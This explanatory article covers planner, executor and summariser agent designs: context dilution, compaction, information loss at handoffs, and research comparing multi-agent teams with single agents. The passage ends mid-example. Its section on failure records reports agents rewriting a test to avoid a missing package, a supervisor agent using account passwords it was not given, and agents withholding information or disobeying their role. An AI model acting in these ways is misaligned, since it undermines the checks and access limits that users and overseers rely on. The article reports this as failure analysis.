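# Planner, executor and summariser agents: how language-model teams divide work and what their summaries lose

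## What planner, executor and summariser agents are

A planner–executor system splits one long task among several language-model agents. The planner divides the task and decides what happens next. Executors carry out the parts, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The agents send each other short written messages. The summariser is whichever agent, or step within an agent, shortens a long record for another reader. Often it is the executor writing its last message. Developers also call the planner an orchestrator or lead agent, and the executors workers or subagents. *InconLens* (2026) counts designs with one central coordinating agent among the most widely used in practice. Everyday products use them too. For example, Claude Code, a programming assistant, can start subagents, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines each as "an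 isolated Claude instance with its own context window".

Dividing the work this way keeps each agent's working text short. But every summary leaves something out, and the agent writing it may have no way to tell what the next agent needs.

### Tokens, context and the loop

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A page of English prose contains several hundred. A model's context is all the text it takes as input when it writes its next output: its instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and anything its tools have returned. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can contain.

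Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request for a tool, software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model writes again, until the task is done. The agent's record is the complete log of what it saw and did. In a plain loop, the record and the context are the same. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes how tool results, reasoning and messages accumulate there until the agent hits the token limit or its user is paying for text that no longer helps.

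The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to send the whole growing history again at every step. The total number of tokens the model reads therefore rises with the square of the number of steps, as *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) shows. Accuracy may also suffer, because models tend to use a relevant sentence less reliably when a lot of other text surrounds it. The next section covers this problem, called context dilution.

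An agent working alone can shorten its record by compaction, which means replacing the record with a summary and continuing from there. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". Dividing the work among agents moves this risk to the handoffs, where one agent continues from another's text instead of from the full record.

Plan-then-execute designs grew out of the single loop used in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), where one model alternated between written thoughts, actions and observations in one growing context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, traces early versions of divided work to robotics and classical planning. Its examples are SayCan, which weighted a model's proposed steps by what a robot could actually do, and LLM+P, which had the model translate a problem for a conventional planning program. *Plan-and-Execute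 Agents* (2023), from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, cited growing prompts as its reason for leaving the ReAct pattern and drew on the BabyAGI project and a paper on "Plan-and-Solve" prompting. In its design, one model call wrote the whole list of steps and an executor worked through them, but the list was never revised. In the same month, ReWOO had a planner write every step in advance, with placeholders for results still to come. Workers filled the placeholders, and a "solver" read the steps and results together. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Xu and colleagues measured about 2,000 tokens per question for ReWOO against 9,800 for ReAct, with 42.4 per cent of answers right against 40.8. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) added a replanning step, and by November of that year Fourney, Bansal and colleagues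 had built *Magentic-One* (2024), a Microsoft system whose planner checks progress after every action.

### One cycle, step by step

Magentic-One is a useful example because its paper describes the cycle in detail. When a request arrives, the planner first fills in a "task ledger" with facts the user gave, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then reads a short description of each executor and writes a plan in ordinary prose, naming the executor for each step.

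The planner uses the plan to write a brief, which is the instruction to one executor. This is the first point at which the text gets shorter. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from web browsing. The user asks the system to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, and the planner turns this into two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. How much the executor sees beyond its brief depends on the design. In the version of Magentic-One that *AgentX* (2025) ran, every agent also received the fact sheet and the plan. A Claude Code subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, so if the planner leaves one of the user's wishes out of the brief, the subagent may never receive it.

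The executor now uses its tools. Magentic-One's web agent converts each instruction into a single browser action and returns a screenshot with a written description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the person who knows what to do cannot touch the machine. Text is lost at this stage too. For example, the executor in Plan-and-Act discards redundant page code after each action.

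The executor then writes its report, and this step usually loses the most information. In Claude Code, the tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the agent that called it, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to Anthropic's guide to context engineering. That is a reduction of at least ten to one and often far more. The executor decides what to keep, and it may have little besides the brief to guide that decision.

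The planner uses the report to revise the plan. Magentic-One's planner checks whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress, then decides which agent should act next and with what instruction. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes two, the planner works out what went wrong, updates the ledger and writes a new plan, and all the agents clear their contexts. This step also loses much of the earlier detail, because the agents then continue from the ledger and the plan, although the planner reviews the full transcript before it gives its final answer. Plan-and-Act writes a new plan after every step. For example, once the executor has opened the Contributors page, the next version of the plan includes the top contributor's name, so the plan also serves as the system's memory.

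How often a planner should revise is an open design choice. *The Horizon Gap* reports a study of tool-calling tasks on structured data in which making a complete plan and revising it only on demand matched the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning with a third to a half of the tokens. Those tasks were well defined, so the result may not hold for a web page that changes while the agent is using it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an executor can fail, by departing from a good plan or by faithfully following a bad one. In its tests, executors built for the particular kind of plan raised success on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, from 48 to 92 per cent, but choosing the right kind of plan for each task remained unsolved. Replanning can correct either failure only if what the planner reads contains evidence of the problem.

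### An invented example: six hotel pages

In an invented example with made-up numbers, a user asks for a hotel room that costs under $150 a night in total. The planner has six candidate hotels and starts six executors, each instructed to "find the nightly price of this hotel". Each executor reads a 5,000-token web page and returns a 50-token report.

The planner reads 300 tokens of reports instead of 30,000 tokens of web pages. Ignoring instructions, the agents together read 30,300 tokens. A single agent that opened the pages one after another and re-read its history each time would have read 5,000 tokens after opening the first page, 10,000 after the second and so on up to 30,000 after the last, for a total of 105,000.

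Suppose one hotel advertises a room at $140 a night and adds, far down the page, a compulsory fee of $40 a night. The executor reports the hotel's name, the $140 price and a line about the location, but not the fee. The cheapest of the other five hotels charges $148 with everything included. The planner picks the $140 room, and the user pays $180 a night even though the $148 room met the request.

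Everything in the report is true, but the planner cannot discover the mistake from it, because a hotel that really cost $140 would have produced the same report. A cautious planner might routinely send an executor back to check for fees, but nothing in the 300 tokens singles out this hotel. The report had room for "plus $40 compulsory fee", which takes only a few tokens. The mistake began with the brief, which called for a price but left out the user's $150 limit for the whole bill.

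A single agent with all six pages in its context would have had access to the fee, though it might still have missed one line in 30,000 tokens.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory makes this loss exact. Let Y be the correct answer to some question, for instance whether the hotel costs less than $150. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone has read anything:

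H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y and p(y) is the probability of each. Two equally likely answers give an entropy of one bit, and a certain answer gives zero. Let R be the executor's record. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for a reader who has R. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

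or how much R reduces the uncertainty about Y.

Suppose now that the executor writes a summary S from R and from nothing else. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; R).

The summary can't carry more information about the answer than the record did, however skilfully the executor writes it. I(Y; S) equals I(Y; R) when S preserves everything in R that bears on Y. In the hotel example, suppose half of all hotels advertising $140 add the $40 fee. Given the advertised price, whether the room fits the budget has an entropy of one bit. The full page settles it, so I(Y; R) is one bit. The report "$140" is the same with or without the fee, so I(Y; S) is zero. A report that stated whether there was a fee would have carried the full bit in a few more words.

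*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to teams of agents. The proof is that a reader who has the record can write the same summary from it, apply any method of answering from that summary, and make errors at exactly the same rate. The lowest error rate achievable from the record is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable from the summary, so a single agent with the full record should do at least as well as a team that works from messages about it.

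"Achievable" matters in that argument because the inequality concerns the best possible reader, and language models are not that. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this with a degraded record, R′, which stands for what the single agent in effect gets out of a long context. S cannot carry more information than R, but it can carry more than R′, so a good summary can be more useful than a badly read original. According to *PACE* (2026), the bound applies in practice when the team and the single agent spend the same number of reasoning tokens and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows.

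Splitting the work among agents therefore adds no information by itself. If a team does better than one agent, it must be because the team uses the text better, gathers more text, or does more computation.

Of these, the effect of extra computation is the easiest to mistake for a benefit of teamwork. Several agents usually generate more tokens than one, and a single agent might have improved as much with the same number. An equal-budget comparison controls for this by giving the team and the single-agent baseline (the same model doing the whole task alone) the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela ran one on questions that require several linked facts. Their main team had a planner, a series of workers that shared the token budget equally, and an aggregator that combined the results. With 500 tokens of reasoning, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent answered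 39.0 per cent correctly and this team 37.6. The single agent scored highest or statistically tied with the highest scorer at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any useful reasoning. The questions were short, though, so the single agent had little text to keep track of.

When a team gathers more text, its comparison with a single agent changes because the two no longer have the same record. Six executors can open six pages at once, and within a time limit they may reach pages that one agent would never have opened. *PACE* lists parallel external tools among the ways around the bound, along with tasks that require separate contexts. A theorem by Ao and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen (2026) review in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, covers the opposite case, where delegation brings in no new signals from outside. An ideal central decision-maker with the same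 information then does at least as well as any network of delegates.

That leaves better use of the text, and here Anchan and Sen offer a way of doing the sums. A single agent pays an "attention tax", the extra failures that come with a longer context. A team pays a "handoff tax", the failures that come from working with a summary. Their illustration is an agent checking a ledger, where every transaction adds 400 tokens and a summary takes 300. They assume that a fresh agent fails on about 1 per cent of transactions, and that a single agent's failure rate climbs with its context to 5 per cent by the twenty-second transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth. If the loss rises in a straight line with context length, a chain of agents that hands over after every transaction wins once the number of transactions exceeds

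2(h + λs) / (λk),

where h is the loss at each handoff, s the length of the summary, k the tokens each transaction adds, and λ the extra loss per token of context. (Loss here is the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that losses at successive steps add up.) With h at 0.02, roughly a 2 per cent chance of failure per handoff, the formula gives 21.5. One agent should check ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and the chain does better from 22 onwards. Handing over every four or five transactions would be better still, since the chain then pays the handoff tax less often. If λ is zero, so that length does no harm, the single agent never loses, which is the conclusion Tran and Kiela reach for a perfect reader.

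Anchan and Sen then generated 100 artificial ledgers at each length and tested both the chain and the single agent on them using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The chain used a new agent every five transactions. At 20 transactions, the chain reached the correct final balance on 64 per cent of ledgers and the single agent on 49 per cent. The figures were 18 and 4 per cent at 50 transactions, and 10 and 0 per cent at 100. Writing notes used tokens beyond the matched budget for each step, so the chain generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, and some of its lead there may come from those extra tokens. At 100 transactions the two generated almost the same number of tokens and the chain still did better, though its accuracy was too low for accounting work.

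The handoff notes in that experiment had an advantage over the hotel reports because Anchan and Sen had built the task and could specify exactly what the next agent would need. They told each outgoing agent to write down the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. Apart from what the balance already contained, no entry in their ledgers depended on a transaction more than twelve steps back.

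## Does separating planning from execution keep the context clean?

In Anchan and Sen's formula, a chain of agents can beat a single agent only if λ, the extra loss per token of context, is greater than zero. Other researchers have measured that loss and disagree about its cause. The cause matters because a fresh context helps only if the text it leaves out was hurting performance.

### What a long context does to accuracy

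A model can fail on a long input because it misses the relevant sentence, or because it finds the sentence but reasons badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the two separately. They took short problems, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with essays by Paul Graham. In one test they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question exactly, and in another they asked for the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2 per cent compared with the short versions.

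The drop remained when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, and when they moved the facts right next to the question. Results for larger commercial models of the time varied widely. With 30,000 blank tokens in the gap, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on school mathematics problems and Claude 3.5 scored 6 points lower, while Gemini scored 6 points higher. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o lost 1 point and Gemini about 4, but Claude 3.5 lost almost 68. Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler so the model could not attend to it, while keeping the question just as far from the facts. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone reduces it.

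Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the harm comes mostly from what the added text contains. When a model writes its next token, it gives every earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to one. The share that goes to the relevant passage is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ)),

where s* is the passage's attention score and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of everything else. Thousands of unrelated tokens with low scores add little to the sum. A handful of near-copies of the passage can cut a* in half.

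To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of similar sentences about the secret codes of other things. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 100 per cent of questions correctly with neutral text of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but only 11 to 21 per cent with the similar sentences. Across five small models and more than 126,000 trials at shorter lengths, the attention left on the right sentence explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 per cent.

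The fall to 11 per cent overstates the problem, though, because some of the added sentences gave the river itself a different code. Nothing in the text marked 4821 as the right one, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such contradiction, accuracy stayed at 97 to 100 per cent. An agent's record contains more realistic conflicts, such as a price checked twice or a file before and after an edit. The latest value is usually the right one, but the model has to work out which value is the latest. Liu cites earlier research in which accuracy fell steadily towards zero as outdated values accumulated.

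Liu also found that, at 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. This is probably because masking leaves long gaps in the position numbers, of a kind that never occur in training. Masking therefore can't isolate the effect of length. It is unclear why 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered the same model's score on multiple-choice questions from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent. Length may still harm reasoning even where it does not harm retrieval.

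Anthropic suggests two further causes in its guide to context engineering. A context of n tokens contains n² pairs of tokens that might be related, and the model has to spread its attention over all of them. Training texts are also mostly short, so models get little practice in connecting passages that are far apart. Both causes are plausible, but the guide includes no experiment to separate them.

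The newest models are much better at finding things in long contexts. A common test, MRCR v2, deliberately places several nearly identical requests in one long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 77 per cent at 128,000 tokens and 26.3 per cent at a million, according to R&D World. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent at a million tokens and its successor Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76. For the version with eight such requests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 73.8 per cent between 512,000 and a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and 96.3 per cent over the same ranges, so dilution has almost disappeared in less than a year, at least for this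 kind of retrieval.

Connecting many facts remains harder. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models long lists of real scientific papers and their references, and asked whether a chain of citations linked one paper to another. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance, mostly because they answered "no". Four of the eight models never correctly counted how many papers a chain could reach. Every fact the models needed was in the context. But the decline followed the number of reasoning steps, so it is weak evidence about the effect of context length. An executor with a shorter list would also have fewer of the links.

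The closest evidence to ordinary agent work comes from web research. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four large open models on questions that can take dozens of searches. As the record grew, and long before it filled the context window, more and more runs ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had marked as uncertain. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, 53.4 per cent of Qwen3.5's runs ended in one of these two ways. Such endings were common among failed runs even for questions that the same model usually got right, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

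Failed searches seem to cause much of the problem. Among runs of similar length by GLM-4.7, one of the models, those with a larger share of fruitless steps generally ended this way more often. Xia and colleagues also tried telling agents to keep searching, up to twice per run, but this barely helped. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7's rate went from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent. If agents stop searching because of the accumulated record, removing some of it should help more than adding another instruction. Giving each part of the search to a fresh executor is one way to do that.

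### One model, two roles or three on MCPBench

Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, tested whether dividing the roles improves the planning itself. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. It starts from the worry that a single agent's plans get buried under raw tool output, repeated attempts and error logs. Sompalle built three systems from GPT-4o:

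- In the first, one model planned, called the tools and kept its own memory in a single context.
- In the second, a planner and an executor had separate roles but read and wrote the same state buffer, a common store of what had happened so far.
- In the third, planning, execution and memory each ran on a separate server, and the system consulted the memory only on demand.

The tasks came from MCPBench, which connects a model to live services such as financial data and academic search, and requires it to combine several tools. Sompalle tested the systems with 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 and 25 distractors, which are extra tool sources that a task does not need. Each of the three systems worked on 15 tasks at each level, with the same instructions and tools.

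Sompalle's slides break down quality only for the condition with few distractors, where the single model produced better work than the fully separated system. On a scale from 0 to 10, the single model scored 8.08 for filling in tool settings correctly and the separated system scored 7.12. For choosing suitable tools, the scores were 7.80 and 6.94. The other three differences were small: 7.49 against 7.37 for basing statements on tool results, 5.95 against 5.67 for following the order of dependent steps, and 4.77 against 4.63 for plan effectiveness. With 15 tasks per configuration, gaps as small as the last one may be chance. The system with the shared buffer did not come first on any of the five measures.

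All three systems completed every task, but this mainly shows that "completed" is an easy standard, since the best planning score was below 5 out of 10.

Separation did better on the growth in running time, the only cost that the slides report:

| | One model | Shared buffer | Fully separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 distractors | 71 s | 108 s | 189 s |
| 25 distractors | 231 s | 244 s | 260 s |
| Growth | 3.24× | 2.26× | 1.38× |

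The single model was still the fastest at 25 distractors, although Sompalle takes these figures to mean that role separation performs better at scale. The separated system's ratio is low largely because it was slow to begin with. If each system kept adding time at its average rate, the two would take equally long at about 31 distractors, more than the experiment tested.

A shorter context may well explain the slower growth, since a single model has to re-read everything the distractors add to its context. The experiment does not measure this directly, because the systems also differ in how many messages they exchange. The separated system's additional messages probably account for much of the extra 118 seconds it needed with six distractors.

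Quality scores were lower, however, when planning was separated from execution. Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o used the raw record of its tool calls as a kind of written reasoning, so removing it made the planning worse. The abstract of *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* calls this a "context-reasoning trade-off". The explanation fits the scores, but a proper test would give the separated planner the raw record and change nothing else. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a newer one might lose less from a crowded context or need the record less.

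### Short contexts without a second agent

A system does not need separate roles to keep its contexts short. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol long tasks under several context limits and had each model compact its own record whenever it approached the limit. The tightest limits were between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, depending on the task. Across six sets of tasks, including programming and research questions, the models scored between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher than they did with their full history. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

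They then restarted the context after every action, which is as often as possible. At each step the model received the task and a written description of the current state, took one action, updated the description and discarded everything else. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 70.0 with the full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4 per cent, compared with 84.4. On a set of command-line tasks, Opus's score rose from 47.2 to 51.8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 87.6 to 84.3. The longest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

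This is stronger evidence that careful compaction does little harm than that it fixes dilution, because the typical full history in the same two sets of tasks was only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens long, which current models handle well. The result still weakens the case for dividing roles just to save space, because a single agent writing notes to itself achieved the same reduction.

Xia and colleagues made a more direct comparison, on searches where the record did cause trouble. One method let the main agent hand parts of a search to sub-agents that returned only summaries. The others kept a single agent and shortened its record by summarising it, deleting old tool results or both. With Qwen3.5, the plain agent averaged 54.4 per cent over three sets of questions, the best single-agent method 62.9 and the sub-agents 64.9. With GLM-4.7, the plain agent scored 51.8 per cent and the sub-agents 57.5,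 but a single agent that summarised its record at a fixed length scored 60.4. Xia and colleagues conclude that sub-agents suit models that are already strong at agent work. That is a reasonable reading, though the comparison covers only two models.

Most of the improvement therefore came from clearing the record, which either arrangement can do. Some came from longer searches, since agents that did not give up kept searching. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 with sub-agents made 57.4 tool calls per question, against 21.7 for the plain agent, and its accuracy rose from 35 to 54 per cent. Xia and colleagues also ran the plain agent several times on each question, dropped the runs that ended in giving up or in an uncertain answer, and combined the rest. On the question sets where giving up was less common, the combined answers matched or beat those from the methods that shortened the record, for the same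 number of tool calls.

### A shared notebook for planning trips

A separate planner can still have access to what happened earlier. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planner–executor systems, varied which agents had a memory of past steps. With GPT-5 as planner and the smaller GPT-5-mini as executor, the team scored 69.5 per cent when neither agent had a memory. It scored 85.2 when each had its own, 86.2 when they shared one and 86.6 when only the planner had one. The last three scores are too close to separate, so the improvement came from the planner's access to the history. Sharing a memory did no measurable harm in this pair, although Sompalle calls a shared buffer the worst of both worlds.

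Sharing a store also avoids the loss in the hotel example, where an executor's report left out a compulsory fee. Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, built a travel-planning team around this idea. Its tasks come from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a user asks for a trip of three, five or seven days and an agent must find flights, hotels, restaurants and sights in a database of about four million entries. A plan passes only if it satisfies all of the user's stated requirements, such as a budget, and all of the benchmark's common-sense rules.

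The team has one executor, which Ou and colleagues call an expert, for each kind of booking. An orchestrator reads the user's request and the team's public conversation and picks the expert to act next. That expert searches the database, and only that expert receives the raw results. It posts its suggestion to the conversation, while the software copies its search results into a shared notebook. Once the orchestrator judges that the team has gathered enough, a component called the plan summariser passes the request and the notebook to the plan compiler. The compiler, another language model, writes the itinerary and revises it in exchanges with a critic.

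Despite its name, the plan summariser is ordinary software, not a language model, and it passes the notebook's contents to the compiler. No model decides what enters the notebook or rewords it on the way, so a flight number reaches the compiler exactly as the database returned it. A flight number with one wrong digit is useless, and a model that has followed a long conversation may easily produce one. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the compiler has the search results themselves instead of a summary, so this handoff loses nothing that the experts found, though it cannot supply anything they never searched for.

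This makes the compiler's context longer, because it reads the notebook, the conversation and the request together. The experts never receive each other's search results, and the orchestrator never receives the notebook. The design keeps most of the contexts clean and lets the compiler's fill up, at the step where the details have to be right.

Ou and colleagues first tested the notebook with GPT-4o and the experts speaking in a fixed order. Without the notebook, 17.5 per cent of the plans named at least one flight, hotel or other item that did not exist in the database. The notebook reduced errors from such hallucinated details by 18 per cent and removed more than half of the false flight numbers. With it, the plans met 39.8 per cent of the user's individual requirements, up from 12.9 per cent. The share of plans that satisfied every requirement and every rule rose from 1.25 to 5 per cent.

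A single GPT-4o agent also scored 1.25 per cent, so splitting the work among experts did not improve the score until the compiler could read their search results.

A store like this can take other forms, such as the files that Anthropic's research system uses in place of some messages. An agent can also search a store instead of reading all of it, which keeps the agent's context short. Belcak and colleagues illustrate the need for search with an agent that tosses a coin many times and must later recall one particular toss. Any summary of limited length will eventually lose some tosses, but an agent that can search a complete log will find the right one. OpenAI has added a similar feature to Codex, its coding agent, so GPT-6 Astra can search its earlier context windows for details missing from its notes. Searching works only if the agent realises something is missing, and in the hotel example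 the planner had no reason to look for a fee.

The second travel experiment replaced the fixed order with the orchestrator. A late booking can force a change to an earlier one. In one example from Ou and colleagues, the only restaurant with vegetarian food pushes the trip over budget, so the team has to go back and find a cheaper flight, which a fixed order doesn't allow. The orchestrator returned to the transport expert 0.66 times per trip on average and to the hotel expert 0.63 times, but hardly ever to the other two.

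Failures fell in the areas the orchestrator returned to. The plans broke 11.0 per cent of hotel constraints, down from 24.5 per cent, and 13.2 per cent of transport constraints, down from 18.2 per cent. Failures over restaurants rose from 3.9 to 6.3 per cent, and those over sights stayed about the same. The orchestrator seems to have moved the team's effort towards the areas with the most errors, making results somewhat worse elsewhere.

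The longer conversations also ran into a limit, so the GPT-4o team delivered a plan for 83.75 per cent of requests instead of 96.25. The share of individual requirements met fell back from 39.8 to 24.7 per cent, even though slightly more plans passed in full. Ou and colleagues read this as a sign that the team was better at making the parts of a plan fit together. The evidence for this is thin with GPT-4o. Every rate in the study that counts whole plans is a multiple of 1.25 per cent, which suggests a test of 80 trips. If so, the orchestrator added one successful plan with GPT-4o and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.

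| Share of trips with a fully valid plan | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| Experts in fixed order, no notebook | 1.25% | – |
| Experts in fixed order, with notebook | 5% | 15% |
| Orchestrator and notebook | 6.25% | 25% |

Even the best team failed on three-quarters of the trips and delivered no plan for one request in eight. Ou and colleagues also didn't give the single agent an equal budget. The team had a critic to correct its drafts and could send experts back to search again, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation. The effect of the notebook is easier to interpret because the two GPT-4o teams in that test used the same experts in the same order and differed only in whether the compiler could read the experts' findings.

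## Simulated software companies and the records of their failures

The travel team could copy search results into its notebook word for word because they were already in their final form. Requirements and designs are harder to pass on. Two influential systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, tried to pass them on by simulating a software company. The user asks for a program, such as a chess game, and agents with job titles design, write and test it. The agents exchange documents in MetaGPT and talk to each other in ChatDev.

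### Documents or dialogue

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) arranges five agents like an assembly line. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect uses this to write a list of files, data structures and interfaces, with a diagram of how the parts call one another. A project manager divides up the work, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. Each agent writes its document in a format set for its role and publishes it to a pool that the others can read. An agent starts work only when the documents it depends on have been published.

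Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, where a message changes as players whisper it down a line. The shared message pool helps because the engineer can read the original requirements, not just the architect's version. The fixed formats are meant to prevent missing or irrelevant content, but a format covers only what its designer thought of. For example, a hotel form with a box for the price but none for fees would always leave out a compulsory fee.

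*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the conversation but limits it to two agents at a time. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, each split into smaller tasks. In each task an instructor, such as a code reviewer, talks to an assistant, such as a programmer, for up to ten rounds. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase, partly because the full discussion would not fit in the context window and partly to keep the next pair focused.

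Qian and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent code that is incomplete, doesn't run or doesn't match the request. They blamed much of this on vague instructions, so they had the assistant ask for specifics before answering, such as the exact name of a library the program needs. In planner–executor terms, the executor can question its instructions, which can help only if it notices that something is unclear. They measured quality by multiplying the share of programs without unfinished parts, the share that run, and a measure of similarity to the request. Removing the questions lowered ChatDev's score from 0.395 to 0.309. Removing the agents' role descriptions had a larger effect, lowering it to 0.221.

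Each group found that its own system worked better. Hong and colleagues rated how well the programs ran on seven tasks, using a scale from 1 to 4, and gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88 per cent of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41 per cent of MetaGPT's. The tasks and scales differed, so we can't tell from these results whether agents work better by exchanging documents or through dialogue.

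The evidence that either company beats a single agent is also weak. Hong and colleagues found that a lone engineer agent scored 1.0 out of 4 and a team of four scored 4.0, but they used only two tasks. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, a single-agent program called GPT-Engineer had a quality score of 0.142, close to MetaGPT's 0.152 and far below ChatDev's. However, the comparison did not control for token use. GPT-Engineer used about 7,200 tokens per program, against 22,900 for ChatDev and 29,300 for MetaGPT.

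### Labelling 1,642 runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected the records of both systems and five others, including Magentic-One. The seven systems' failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent, although the tasks differed between systems.

Cemri and colleagues drew their failure types from the records instead of starting with a list. Six experts examined 150 records from five of the systems and noted whatever went wrong, until further records revealed no new kinds of failure. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent a little over 20 hours on them. Even if the six divided the records equally, each would have had to read about five lines a second, so they must have skimmed much of the text.

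Three annotators then labelled the same five records independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times with different records. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The average in the final rounds was 0.88, which is high, though by then the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their differences.

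Cemri and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o1, as the judge for the full collection. They gave it each record along with the definitions and some labelled examples. On records that the experts had also labelled, 94 per cent of its labels matched theirs, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is about 74 per cent here because most failures are absent from most records. The judge found 77 per cent of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm.

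The latest version of the study covers 1,642 runs and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups:

| Group | Share of labels | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
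| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

One run can have several labels, and the 14 figures add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of all the labels, not of the runs. Figures from an earlier version, based on about 200 runs, are still cited. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives the three groups as 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent.

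### Where information went missing

Five of the modes involve information that an agent lost, withheld, ignored or never asked for, and together they make up about 15 per cent of the labels. In one run, an agent found that a package was not installed, rewrote its test to avoid using it, and later went back to the version that needed it. In another, a music agent asked its supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor looked up the account passwords and used one instead. In a third, an agent received a colleague's correct answer of 49 hours to a maths problem, confirmed the arithmetic, and still gave its own answer of 14.

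In one run of HyperAgent, a system that repairs software, information was lost between an executor and its planner. *HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner with three helpers: a navigator that searches the code, an editor that changes it and an agent that runs tests. The task in this run was to fix a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code. When a user typed an option pylint didn't recognise, it printed a long technical error instead of a short message.

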